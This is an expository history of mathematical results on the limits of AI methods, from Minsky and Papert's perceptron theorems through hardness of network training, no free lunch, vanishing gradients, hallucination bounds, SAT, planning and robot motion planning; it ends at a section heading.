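Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. It is a mathematical study of the kind of machine Frank Rosenblatt had built. The basic component is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold t and 0 if it is not. People mostly remember the book for the fact that one such unit cannot compute exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, the unit would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t that satisfy four inequalities:

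- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last inequality. The right weights therefore do not exist, so training cannot find them.

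Adding one more unit solves the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a network with a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. Both inputs feed the hidden unit and the output unit with weight 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. It then sends −2 to the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5.

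| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew by the early 1960s that hidden units could do this, but they had to choose the weights by hand because no one had a reliable procedure for training the hidden layer.

### Parity and connectedness

The book's main theorems are about a larger machine. In Rosenblatt's design, a layer of detectors is connected to a grid of points, the "retina", and an output unit adds up the detectors' weighted signals. Only the output unit's weights change during training. If each detector can use the whole retina and compute any function of it, the machine can compute anything and there are no limits to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how much of the retina each detector could use, and they defined the "order"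 of a machine as the largest number of points that any of its detectors uses. The restriction was realistic, since each detector in Rosenblatt's Mark I could be connected to at most 40 of the 400 points.

Minsky and Papert then asked what order various tasks require. One task was parity, which means deciding whether the number of active points is odd. With two points, it is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that computing parity requires at least one detector that looks at every point on the retina. Rearranging the points does not change the parity, so one can average the machine's weights over all rearrangements. The total reaching the output unit then depends only on m, the number of active points, and is a polynomial in m of degree no higher than the machine's order. As m goes from 0 to n, the number of points on the retina, the total has to cross the threshold n times, which requires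 a polynomial of degree at least n. For the Mark I, this meant a detector with 400 connections, ten times the machine's limit.

Connectedness means deciding whether all the active points belong to a single object. Here too the required order grows without limit as the retina gets larger, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points some detectors would have to cover many hundreds of points. A simpler argument applies to detectors that each cover only a small patch. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave it in two pieces. Because no detector covers both ends, the effects of the two changes on the total add together. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it even further, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same proof as for exclusive-or,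 with changes at the two ends in place of the two inputs.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. To test connectedness, it can start at one active point, repeatedly mark active neighbours, and then check whether any active point is left unmarked. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Block's reply was reasonable for a model of human perception, which is what Rosenblatt wanted to build, but it was less help to anyone who wanted a useful machine.

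All these theorems assume a single layer of trainable weights and detectors with a limited view. For networks with more trainable layers, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) accepted that people had read the book as proving far more than it did, and that it had been misleading to suggest that one-layer machines were central to the approach.

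Back-propagation later removed the restriction to one trainable layer, but it required a different kind of unit. When a threshold unit's weights change slightly, its output usually stays exactly the same, so the error doesn't show which way to adjust them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams therefore used units whose output rises smoothly. Papert was not very impressed. He cited an experiment in which a network with hidden units needed 2,232 training cycles to learn exclusive-or, and asked whether it was more striking that the network learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, using the name Minsky, added that back-propagation refutes none of the theorems, which are about whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. That is correct, but later networks had hidden layers for which suitable weights did exist.

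### How far the book stopped the research

Olazaran's interviews with many of the surviving participants suggest that research on neural networks was already shrinking before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. This does not fit well with the usual story that the book killed the research for more than a decade. Bernard Widrow's group, one of the three leading American teams, had trouble training networks with several layers and moved to adaptive filters and antennas in the mid-1960s. The team at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and turned to a robot project. By the time the book came out, only Rosenblatt's group was still working on perceptrons, and it was short of money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office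 told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Rosenblatt also knew about the weaknesses. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to separate a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness. He also acknowledged that his simple machines measured similarity by how much two pictures overlapped on the retina, so they found no similarity between a square on the left and the same square on the right.

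Minsky had been making his case against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, so his arguments could have damaged neural network research before his 1969 book with Papert appeared. The two also intended to damage it. Papert admitted that some hostility was behind the work and that they thought neural networks were wasting research money. In 1981 Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book had stopped them. By the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks. Some researchers continued to work on them, particularly in Europe and Japan, but mostly in neuroscience and psychology rather than AI.

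*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) concludes that the theorems did not settle the argument by themselves, and attributes the "official" reading of the book to the growing authority of symbolic AI, the approach based on rules and logic. This part of the account calls for some caution. Olazaran starts from the sociological principle that technical superiority never explains why one side wins a scientific dispute, so he was unlikely to find that it did. His own evidence includes a serious technical problem, since three capable groups had tried to train networks with several layers and none had found a good method. But the chronology does not depend on his theory. The book probably prolonged a decline that was already well advanced, by discouraging newcomers and giving funders a respectable reason to stay away.

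The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou thinks this is the wrong question. In his foreword to the 2017 reissue, he suggests asking what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network research was missing in the 1960s and may still be missing.

### Fitting three units to arbitrary data

Back-propagation worked, but in the 1980s it was very slow, and researchers wanted to know whether a much better training method might exist. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988, journal version 1992), Blum and Rivest gave a discouraging answer for a tiny network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds correctly classifies every example in a list labelled positive or negative. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to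 check, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly.

Blum and Rivest proved this by encoding a known hard puzzle as training data. The puzzle gives a set of items and a list of groups of those items, and the task is to divide the items into two sets so that no group falls entirely in one set. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3, and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 in it, giving 100, 010 and 001. Each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for each of its members, giving 110 and 011, and 000 is also positive. Between them, the two hidden units must reject every negative example. If one unit rejected both 100 and 010, either 1 alone would push it past its threshold. The input 110 would push it further, so the unit would wrongly reject a positive example. The same unit therefore can't reject every item in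 a group. Assigning items 1 and 3 to one unit and item 2 to the other works, and this division also solves the puzzle. Blum and Rivest add six more examples to rule out other ways for the output unit to fit the data. A fast method for training the three units would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and with it every other NP-complete problem.

Blum and Rivest thought their result supported the view that training neural networks is intrinsically difficult. But the proof assumes that the network is fixed in advance, that it must fit the examples perfectly, and that the examples may be as hard as possible. Modern practice differs on all three points, though no single difference is enough to avoid the difficulty completely.

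A larger network helps if it can grow with the data. With one hidden unit for every positive example, each unit can have weights that make it fire only for that example's pattern of 0s and 1s, and the output unit fires if any hidden unit does. These weights are easy to find. The network only memorises its examples and is useless for new ones, but it shows that the difficulty of fitting comes from having too few units. Size alone is not enough, though. Blum and Rivest extended their proof to networks with many more hidden units, for instance n², if the output unit may fire only when all the hidden units do, because the hard cases can include more examples than there are units.

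Changing the inputs can help even more. Blum and Rivest studied a related three-unit network that is also hard to train, in which the output unit computes exclusive-or. They showed that a single threshold unit can fit any data this network can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. A problem with 100 inputs would then have 5,050. Finding the weights becomes a standard problem that computers solve quickly. For exclusive-or itself, the extra input is x₁x₂, and the unit fires when x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0.5.

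Accepting some errors does not remove the worst-case difficulty. Stephen Judd had already shown that, for some networks, getting just two-thirds of the examples right is also NP-complete. Approximate training can exploit the regularities in ordinary data such as photographs and sentences, which nobody arranged to defeat a learning program. This is an observation from experience, and there is no general theorem about which natural data is easy to learn from.

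Theorists have since found evidence that the worst case is even harder than earlier proofs showed. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, by Abrahamsen and colleagues, proved that finding weights that bring the total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect this to be harder than any NP-complete problem. Engineers were training networks with billions of weights at the time, which does not contradict the proof because they never needed a method that works on every possible data set.

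### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) covers programs that search for good solutions by trying one possibility after another. It proves that, averaged over all possible problems on a finite set of points, every search method that never tries the same point twice does equally well. Wolpert had published similar results for learning in 1996.

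An example with three points, A, B and C, shows why. If each point has the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. A learner is given the values at A and B and must predict the value at C. One learner always predicts that C has the same value as B, and another always predicts the opposite value.

| A | B | C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
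| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner predicts the value at C correctly for four of the eight functions. Any other learner, however clever, would do the same, because exactly two functions fit any pair of values at A and B, and those two disagree about C. All search orders also do equally well at finding a point with the value 1. Whatever order a program tries the points in, it succeeds on its first try for four of the functions, on its second for two and on its third for one. The remaining function has no point with the value 1.

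The theorem rules out a learning method that beats all others on every conceivable problem. It does not prove that a general-purpose learning method is impossible, though people sometimes cite it that way. Its average gives every function equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss determines the value at each point. In such a world, past observations would not help predict future ones, so people could not learn anything either.

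Even a little order changes the result. Suppose the value changes at most once from A to C. This excludes 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 and leaves six functions. The learner that guesses "same as B" is now right on four of the six, and the learner that guesses the opposite is right on only two. Real problems have far more order than this. A black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, or about 10⁷⁷, and in nearly every possible labelling of those forms, changing a single pixel would change the label at random. Nobody wants to learn those labellings, since in practice a digit with one altered pixel is almost always still the same digit. A method that uses this fact can be good at a very wide range of useful tasks while being worse than its rivals at labelling noise.

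Practical machine learning never met the theorem's assumption. The theorem does show that every successful learner relies on some expectation about the world, whether or not its designers stated it, and will do badly where that expectation is wrong.

### Signals that fade over long sequences

A result from 1994 concerned networks that read a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a sentence. A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, its state, and computes a new state from the old one and the next item. To train it, back-propagation has to trace an error at the end of the sequence back through every step to whatever caused it. At each step it multiplies the signal by a factor that measures how strongly the new state depends on the old one. If that factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to

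0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

of its original size, and the early part of the sequence has almost no influence on training. With a factor of 1.1 the signal grows nearly 14,000 times instead, and training becomes unstable.

Keeping the factor close to 1 was hard for the networks of the time, as Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. To store one bit of information reliably, such a network has to settle into a state where small random disturbances die away. This happens only if each step shrinks them, and the same factor shrinks the training signal. Making the storage more reliable therefore makes it harder to train the network to store the right information. Sepp Hochreiter had analysed the fading signal in a German student thesis in 1991.

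The result discouraged people from using recurrent networks for language, where a pronoun can refer to something many sentences earlier. But the paper's title says "difficult", not "impossible". The theorem assumes that the network stores information in states that resist disturbance and that training follows the slope of the error. Later designs kept this kind of training but changed how the network stores information.

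Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997. An LSTM has memory cells that carry their contents forward by addition:

new contents = old contents + whatever the network chooses to write

The old contents pass through unchanged, so the factor along this route is 1 and remains 1 over 100 steps. Small trainable "gates" control when a cell is written to and read from, which protects it from irrelevant input. Later versions can also weaken or erase the old contents by multiplying them by a number the network controls. If that number is 0.999, about 90 percent of the signal survives 100 steps.

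The transformer, introduced in 2017, instead shortens the path a signal travels between words. Its attention method takes information directly from any earlier word, so the signal passes through a fixed number of layers however far apart the words are. The drawback is that comparing every word with every other in a 1,000-word text takes about a million comparisons. Very deep image networks had a similar problem carrying signals, but across many layers rather than many time steps. Designers dealt with it by adding each layer's input to its output, so that part of the signal skips the layer.

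This was probably the most useful of these theorems to engineers. Bengio and his colleagues had identified the quantity that was going wrong, and the successful designs were largely ways of keeping it near 1.

### A proof about human-like intelligence

Researchers are now making similar arguments about the systems of the 2020s. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence in any feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in various situations. Her task is to find a program of limited size that matches human behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. They argue that a fast method for doing this would also solve problems that computer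 scientists believe have no fast solution. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will at best be "decoys" that give a false impression of human-like thinking.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). His main objection is that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. It assumes that the examples can come from any source, including one constructed to be as hard to learn from as possible, whereas human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that such behaviour is hard to learn, and accounting for the fact that each learning system is better suited to some patterns than to others.

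Guerzhoy's objection seems right, and the same gap separates Blum and Rivest's theorem from practice. The proof does not depend on any fact about people. The argument would work equally well if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct reading of handwritten digits", yet banks have used networks to read digits since the 1990s. His reply does not show that human-like intelligence is learnable, but it leaves the question as open as it was before the proof.

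### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with apparent confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can avoid it completely. Their proof resembles the one Alan Turing used to show that there are problems no computer can solve. It numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "true" answer to question k as something that none of the first k models answers. Each model is therefore wrong about the question with its own number and every later question.

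The proof is valid, but it defines hallucination as any wrong answer, and it lets the truth be a function invented to contradict the models. The same argument applies to any computer program that answers questions. A model that is wrong on infinitely many questions may still rarely be wrong in practice, because those questions may be so long or strange that nobody ever asks them. The theorem rules out a model that is right about everything, but few people expected such a model, and the theorem gives no information about how often a model will be wrong about medicine or history.

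Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a limit that is more informative about actual error rates. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to make them helpful. Some facts follow no pattern, so that a person's birthday, for instance, cannot be worked out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20 percent wrong. The reasoning goes back to a statistical method that Turing and I. J. Good developed. When many of the facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others, and a model can only guess at those.

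This limit assumes that the model guesses when it does not know and that it is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to its statements match how often such statements occur. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is avoidable without these assumptions. For example, a program that answers only the questions in its database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Headlines that called hallucination mathematically inevitable left this out. Developers already relax these assumptions somewhat by letting models look things up and training them to admit uncertainty.

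Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the fact that models still guess after such training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10 percent sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and risks nothing. The researchers propose telling the model in advance that wrong answers carry a penalty. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent sure, and a model that is 50 percent sure loses a point on average by answering. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in presenting hallucination as fixable, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Only experiments can show whether models trained under such rules would learn to judge their own uncertainty well enough.

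## Proofs that search and planning were intractable

Theorems also pointed to limits on programs that do not learn. To fit lectures into rooms, plan a delivery round or steer a robot arm, a program has to find a combination of choices that work together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of choices. Lighthill blamed this combinatorial explosion for most of AI's disappointments. By the time he wrote, theorists had begun to show that many such problems belong to a family for which nobody knows a method that is both fast and general.

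### What makes a problem hard

A courier can visit three addresses in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, ten in about 3.6 million and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. But a problem with many combinations is not necessarily hard. Twenty names can be arranged in just as many orders as twenty addresses, yet a computer can alphabetize them with fewer than a hundred comparisons. Theorists wanted to know which other problems have such a shortcut.

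Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. The table compares n³ steps with 2ⁿ steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
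| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that make every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ sets of values, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the clauses. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not it can find one quickly.

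In 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto proved that SAT is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Clauses can describe each step of a program that checks solutions, using a variable for each bit of the computer's memory at each moment. The resulting formula has a solution exactly when some proposed answer passes the check. A fast method for SAT could therefore be used to solve any problem in NP quickly, by first turning the problem into a formula. Richard Karp soon translated SAT into problems about routes, map colouring and job schedules, so those are NP-complete as well. If any one of these problems has a fast method, they all do. Most experts believe that none does, but nobody has proved it.

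AI researchers then applied this analysis to their own problems. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, writes that the key problems in game playing, planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". Haigh thinks this ended hopes of an ingenious breakthrough and left AI with methods that worked in some cases but not others. The theorists also took over some of AI's prestige. Two AI researchers shared the Turing Award in 1975, but no others won it until 1994. By Haigh's count, nine theorists received the award in between.

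NP-completeness is a weaker claim than many people thought. Cook and Mitchell (1997) explain in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* that if no fast general method exists, then every method takes an infeasible amount of time on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs may be common or extremely rare. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) noted in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* that AI researchers still fundamentally disagreed about what such proofs implied for their work.

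### Eight queens

A favourite test for search programs was to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. There are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose eight of the 64 squares, and a program that tested a thousand arrangements a second would need 51 days to test them all. But every row and column must hold exactly one queen. The queen in the first row can go in any of eight columns, the next in any of the remaining seven, and so on, which leaves 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 arrangements. The same program could test those in 40 seconds.

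Backtracking avoids most of these as well, because it abandons an arrangement as soon as two queens attack each other. If the program always takes the first safe column in each row, it puts the first five queens in columns 1, 3, 5, 2 and 4. No square in the sixth row is then safe, because the five queens occupy columns 1 to 5 and the first three attack columns 6, 7 and 8 diagonally. The program therefore goes back to the fifth row, moves that queen to column 8, the only other safe square, and continues. An early conflict saves far more work, because two queens that attack each other in the first two rows rule out all 720 ways of arranging the other six.

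A program that looks for every solution in this way reaches the following numbers of safe positions:

| Queens placed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe positions | 8 | 42 | 140 | 344 | 568 | 550 | 312 | 92 |

That is 2,056 positions in all, and the last 92 are the solutions.

Franz Nauck published the 92 solutions to the eight queens puzzle in 1850, and a home computer of the 1980s could find them with a short program. Some informal retellings of AI's history wrongly claim that computers of the 1990s ran on the puzzle for hours without success, and even that it is unsolved today. They also wrongly call it NP-complete. Simple patterns give a solution for any board of four by four or larger without search. Ian Gent, Christopher Jefferson and Peter Nightingale proved in 2017 that a variant is NP-complete. In it, some queens are already on a large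 board, and the program has to decide whether the rest will fit.

### Repairing a bad arrangement

Backtracking struggles on larger boards. In experiments at NASA's Ames Research Center, a standard backtracking program needed about 54 moves on average to place ten queens. With 1,000 queens, it finished within the limit of 100,000 moves in only 13 percent of runs. The researchers had a better method, which Minton, Johnston and colleagues first described in *Solving Large-Scale Constraint-Satisfaction and Scheduling Problems Using a Heuristic Repair Method* (1990) and explained more fully in *Minimizing Conflicts* (1992).

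Their program starts with all the queens on the board, one in each row, even if some attack each other. It picks a queen that is under attack and moves it within its row to the square where the fewest other queens attack it, choosing at random if there is a tie. It repeats this until no queen is under attack. On a four-by-four board, suppose the queens are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 2, and the program picks the one in the last row. All three other queens attack it there. One would attack it in column 1, none in column 3 and one in column 4, so the program moves it to column 3, which solves the puzzle.

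This "min-conflicts" rule needed about 50 moves on average, whether there were ten queens or a million. It solved the million-queen puzzle in under four minutes on a SPARCstation 1, an ordinary workstation of the time, and in under a minute and a half after some optimisation. It needed so few moves partly because the program first placed each queen where it conflicted with the fewest queens already on the board, which left only about 13 of the million in conflict when repairs began. From a random starting position, the number of repairs grew roughly in proportion to the number of queens.

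The idea came from the problem of scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope, which had to make between 10,000 and 30,000 observations a year, subject to limits on power, stray light and the movements of planets and stars. The original software would have taken more than three weeks to schedule one week. Hans-Martin Adorf and Mark Johnston had built a neural network that did much better, and Minton and colleagues wanted to know why. They first suspected that backtracking did worse because its fixed order can keep a program in a region without solutions, but a program that followed random paths did only somewhat better than simple backtracking. They concluded that the network did better because it worked from a complete arrangement, which, unlike a half-finished one, shows how many conflicts each change would cause. Min-conflicts used the same information without the network, ran about ten times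 faster (partly because of a different programming language) and became part of Hubble's scheduling system.

The method did badly at colouring sparse graphs, a task in which a program has to give each point one of three colours so that connected points differ. When each point had about four neighbours, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the graph grew, and a well-known backtracking method did much better. When a point has few neighbours, the number of conflicts gives little guidance about which colour is right.

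### Where the hard formulas are

At the same laboratory, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor asked in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991) why typical cases of NP-complete problems were so often easy. They found that the hard cases were concentrated at a boundary between problems with few constraints and problems with many. A problem with few constraints has many solutions, so a program soon finds one. When there are many constraints, most attempts fail after a few steps, so the program can quickly establish that there is no solution. Near the boundary, many near-solutions look promising until almost the last choice. Even the researchers' carefully built "hard" colouring problems became trivial after three simple steps to simplify them.

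For SAT, where the boundary lies depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque generated random formulas with three variables per clause. According to Cook and Mitchell, programs quickly solved most formulas with a ratio below 3, and those above 6 were only moderately harder. In between, the difficulty rose steeply and peaked where about half the formulas had a solution. *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction* puts that point at about 4.3 clauses per variable.

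A rough calculation shows why there is a boundary at all. A clause with three variables is false for one of the eight combinations of their values, so each random clause leaves 7/8 of the possible assignments on average. With n variables and m clauses, the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

For 50 variables, this gives an average of about 2 million solutions with 150 clauses, 380 with 215 and 0.005 with 300. The average is misleading near the boundary, where a few formulas have very many solutions and about half have none, but it shows how abruptly solutions disappear.

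The boundary is only a guide to which problems are hard. Gent and Walsh (1994) found that regions where formulas are usually easy sometimes contain far harder ones, though larger experiments soon afterwards found no sign of hard formulas in the region with few constraints. Cheeseman and colleagues also found hard route problems well away from the boundary. Random formulas turned out to be a poor model of the ones engineers need to solve.

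### Solvers that learn from contradictions

Min-conflicts inspired a family of SAT programs that start with random values and flip one variable at a time. They were often much better than backtracking at finding solutions, but they could never show that a formula had none. Chip designers usually need to show this, because their formula describes a way for the circuit to go wrong, and the design is correct if no values satisfy it.

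The breakthrough for such problems came around 2000 with an improvement to backtracking called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a formula includes the clauses "not a or not c or d" and "not a or not c or not d". A program sets a to true, then twenty unrelated variables, then c to true. One clause now requires d to be true and the other requires it to be false. Plain backtracking sets c to false, but each time it changes one of the twenty unrelated variables, it may set c to true again and hit the same contradiction, up to about a million times. A learning solver works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds the clause "not a or not c". From then on, setting a to true immediately makes c false. These solvers still search a space that can grow exponentially, but each failure can remove a large part of it.

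Such solvers now routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. When researchers compared twenty-year-old solvers on new computers with new solvers on twenty-year-old computers, they found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to the improvement as better hardware.

Why these solvers work so well is still unclear. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reviews the explanations so far and finds a problem with each. The random-formula boundary explains little about industrial formulas. Many industrial formulas split into loosely connected clusters, which seems to help, but some clustered formulas remain hard. The paper suggests that a solver can often work through an industrial formula chunk by chunk, carrying forward only a short summary of what it has learned. It proves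 that if the chunks are simple enough and the summaries short enough, there is a short proof that the formula has no solution. Formulas for checking that a circuit adds two floating-point numbers correctly in either order have this structure.

Their guarantee that a solver will find the proof assumes an idealised solver that makes the right choices, but there is some evidence from real solvers. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) reports that scrambling formulas with a simple chain-like structure made the necessary summaries larger and slowed the solver down.

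### Planning

A planning program receives a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, loading a parcel requires the truck to be at the depot, and afterwards the parcel is in the truck and no longer on the shelf. The program must find a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

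David Chapman of MIT proved in 1987 that planning in a general notation of this kind is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every problem whether a plan exists. He showed how to turn any computer program into a planning problem in which each action performs one step of the computation and the goal is for the program to stop. Turing had already proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. However, Chapman's construction needs an unlimited supply of objects to represent the computer's memory, which real planning problems do not have.

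In 1994 Tom Bylander analysed planning with a fixed, finite list of facts. A program can then always determine whether a plan exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that class, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to the class. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE, since a computer can test possible solutions one after another in the same memory.

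Planning is probably harder than anything in NP, because a plan may be too long to check quickly. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 30 discs this takes more than a billion moves, although the problem can be described in half a page. *Scaling-up AI Systems* (Selman, Gomes and Williams, 2017) ranks planning above SAT and scheduling in difficulty, level with a bounded version of chess. Choosing only the next action and then planning again does not help much. According to the lecture slides *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning*, most of the hardness results still apply, because a robot generally can't know that an action is a good start unless it knows that the rest of a plan exists.

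In practice, people rarely want plans with a billion steps, so in 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman fixed the length of the plan in advance and turned the problem into a SAT formula, with a variable for each fact and each action at each step. If there is no ten-step plan, the program tries eleven. A plan of modest length is quick to check, so each attempt is a problem in NP, and the planner gets faster whenever SAT solvers do.

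Another group of planners estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never make anything false. A parcel loaded into a truck is also still on the shelf, and the truck is still in every place it has visited. A program can solve this version quickly. Bylander had proved that such problems take only polynomial time when preconditions never require a fact to be false. The planner then uses the length of the solution to decide which situations in the real problem to explore. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner developed the idea in the late 1990s, and Jörg Hoffmann's planner FF, which used it, was one of the best performers at the international planning competition in 2000. The method works well for deliveries, since a truck that goes the wrong way can drive back, but it works poorly when fuel is short, because trucks in the easier version never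 use any up.

### Moving a jointed body among obstacles

A robot arm has to reach its target without hitting anything. For an arm with six joints, each position corresponds to six angles, or a point in a six-dimensional "configuration space". Measuring each angle only to the nearest degree gives 360⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible positions. Obstacles rule out regions of this space whose shapes are very hard to calculate.

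John Reif proved in 1979 that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a jointed body can get from one position to another among obstacles. He designed a body and a set of passages that imitate a computer with limited memory. The positions of the body's parts represent the contents of the memory, and the passages allow only movements that correspond to correct steps of the computation. The body can reach its destination only if the computation ends in a particular result. A larger memory requires more joints. For any fixed number of joints, some exact methods run in polynomial time, but in the 1980s these were far too slow and complicated for a typical six-joint arm.

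In 1996 Lydia Kavraki, Petr Švestka, Jean-Claude Latombe and Mark Overmars published a method that picks robot positions at random, discards any in which the robot would hit something, and tries to connect each remaining position to its neighbours by a simple movement. It never calculates the shapes of the forbidden regions. The connected positions form a road map, on which finding a route is easy. For simulated arms with many joints, a workstation built the map in a few dozen seconds and then found paths in a fraction of a second.

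In 1998, Steven LaValle introduced rapidly exploring random trees, which suit a robot that needs just one path. The program repeatedly picks a random position, finds the closest position it has already reached and takes a small step from there towards the random one, provided the way is clear. Most random positions lie in unexplored regions, so the tree of reached positions spreads quickly.

These methods gave up the guarantee of a correct answer within a known time. If a path exists with some room to spare on either side, the chance of finding it approaches 100 percent as the program takes more samples. If success requires a sample in a gap that makes up a thousandth of the space, the chance that n samples all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 1,000 samples and less than 1 percent for 5,000. If no path exists, the program can run forever without proving it. Narrow gaps are also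 very hard to hit when there are many joints. If each of six angles has to be within a particular tenth of its range, only one random position in a million will work.

### What researchers stopped asking for

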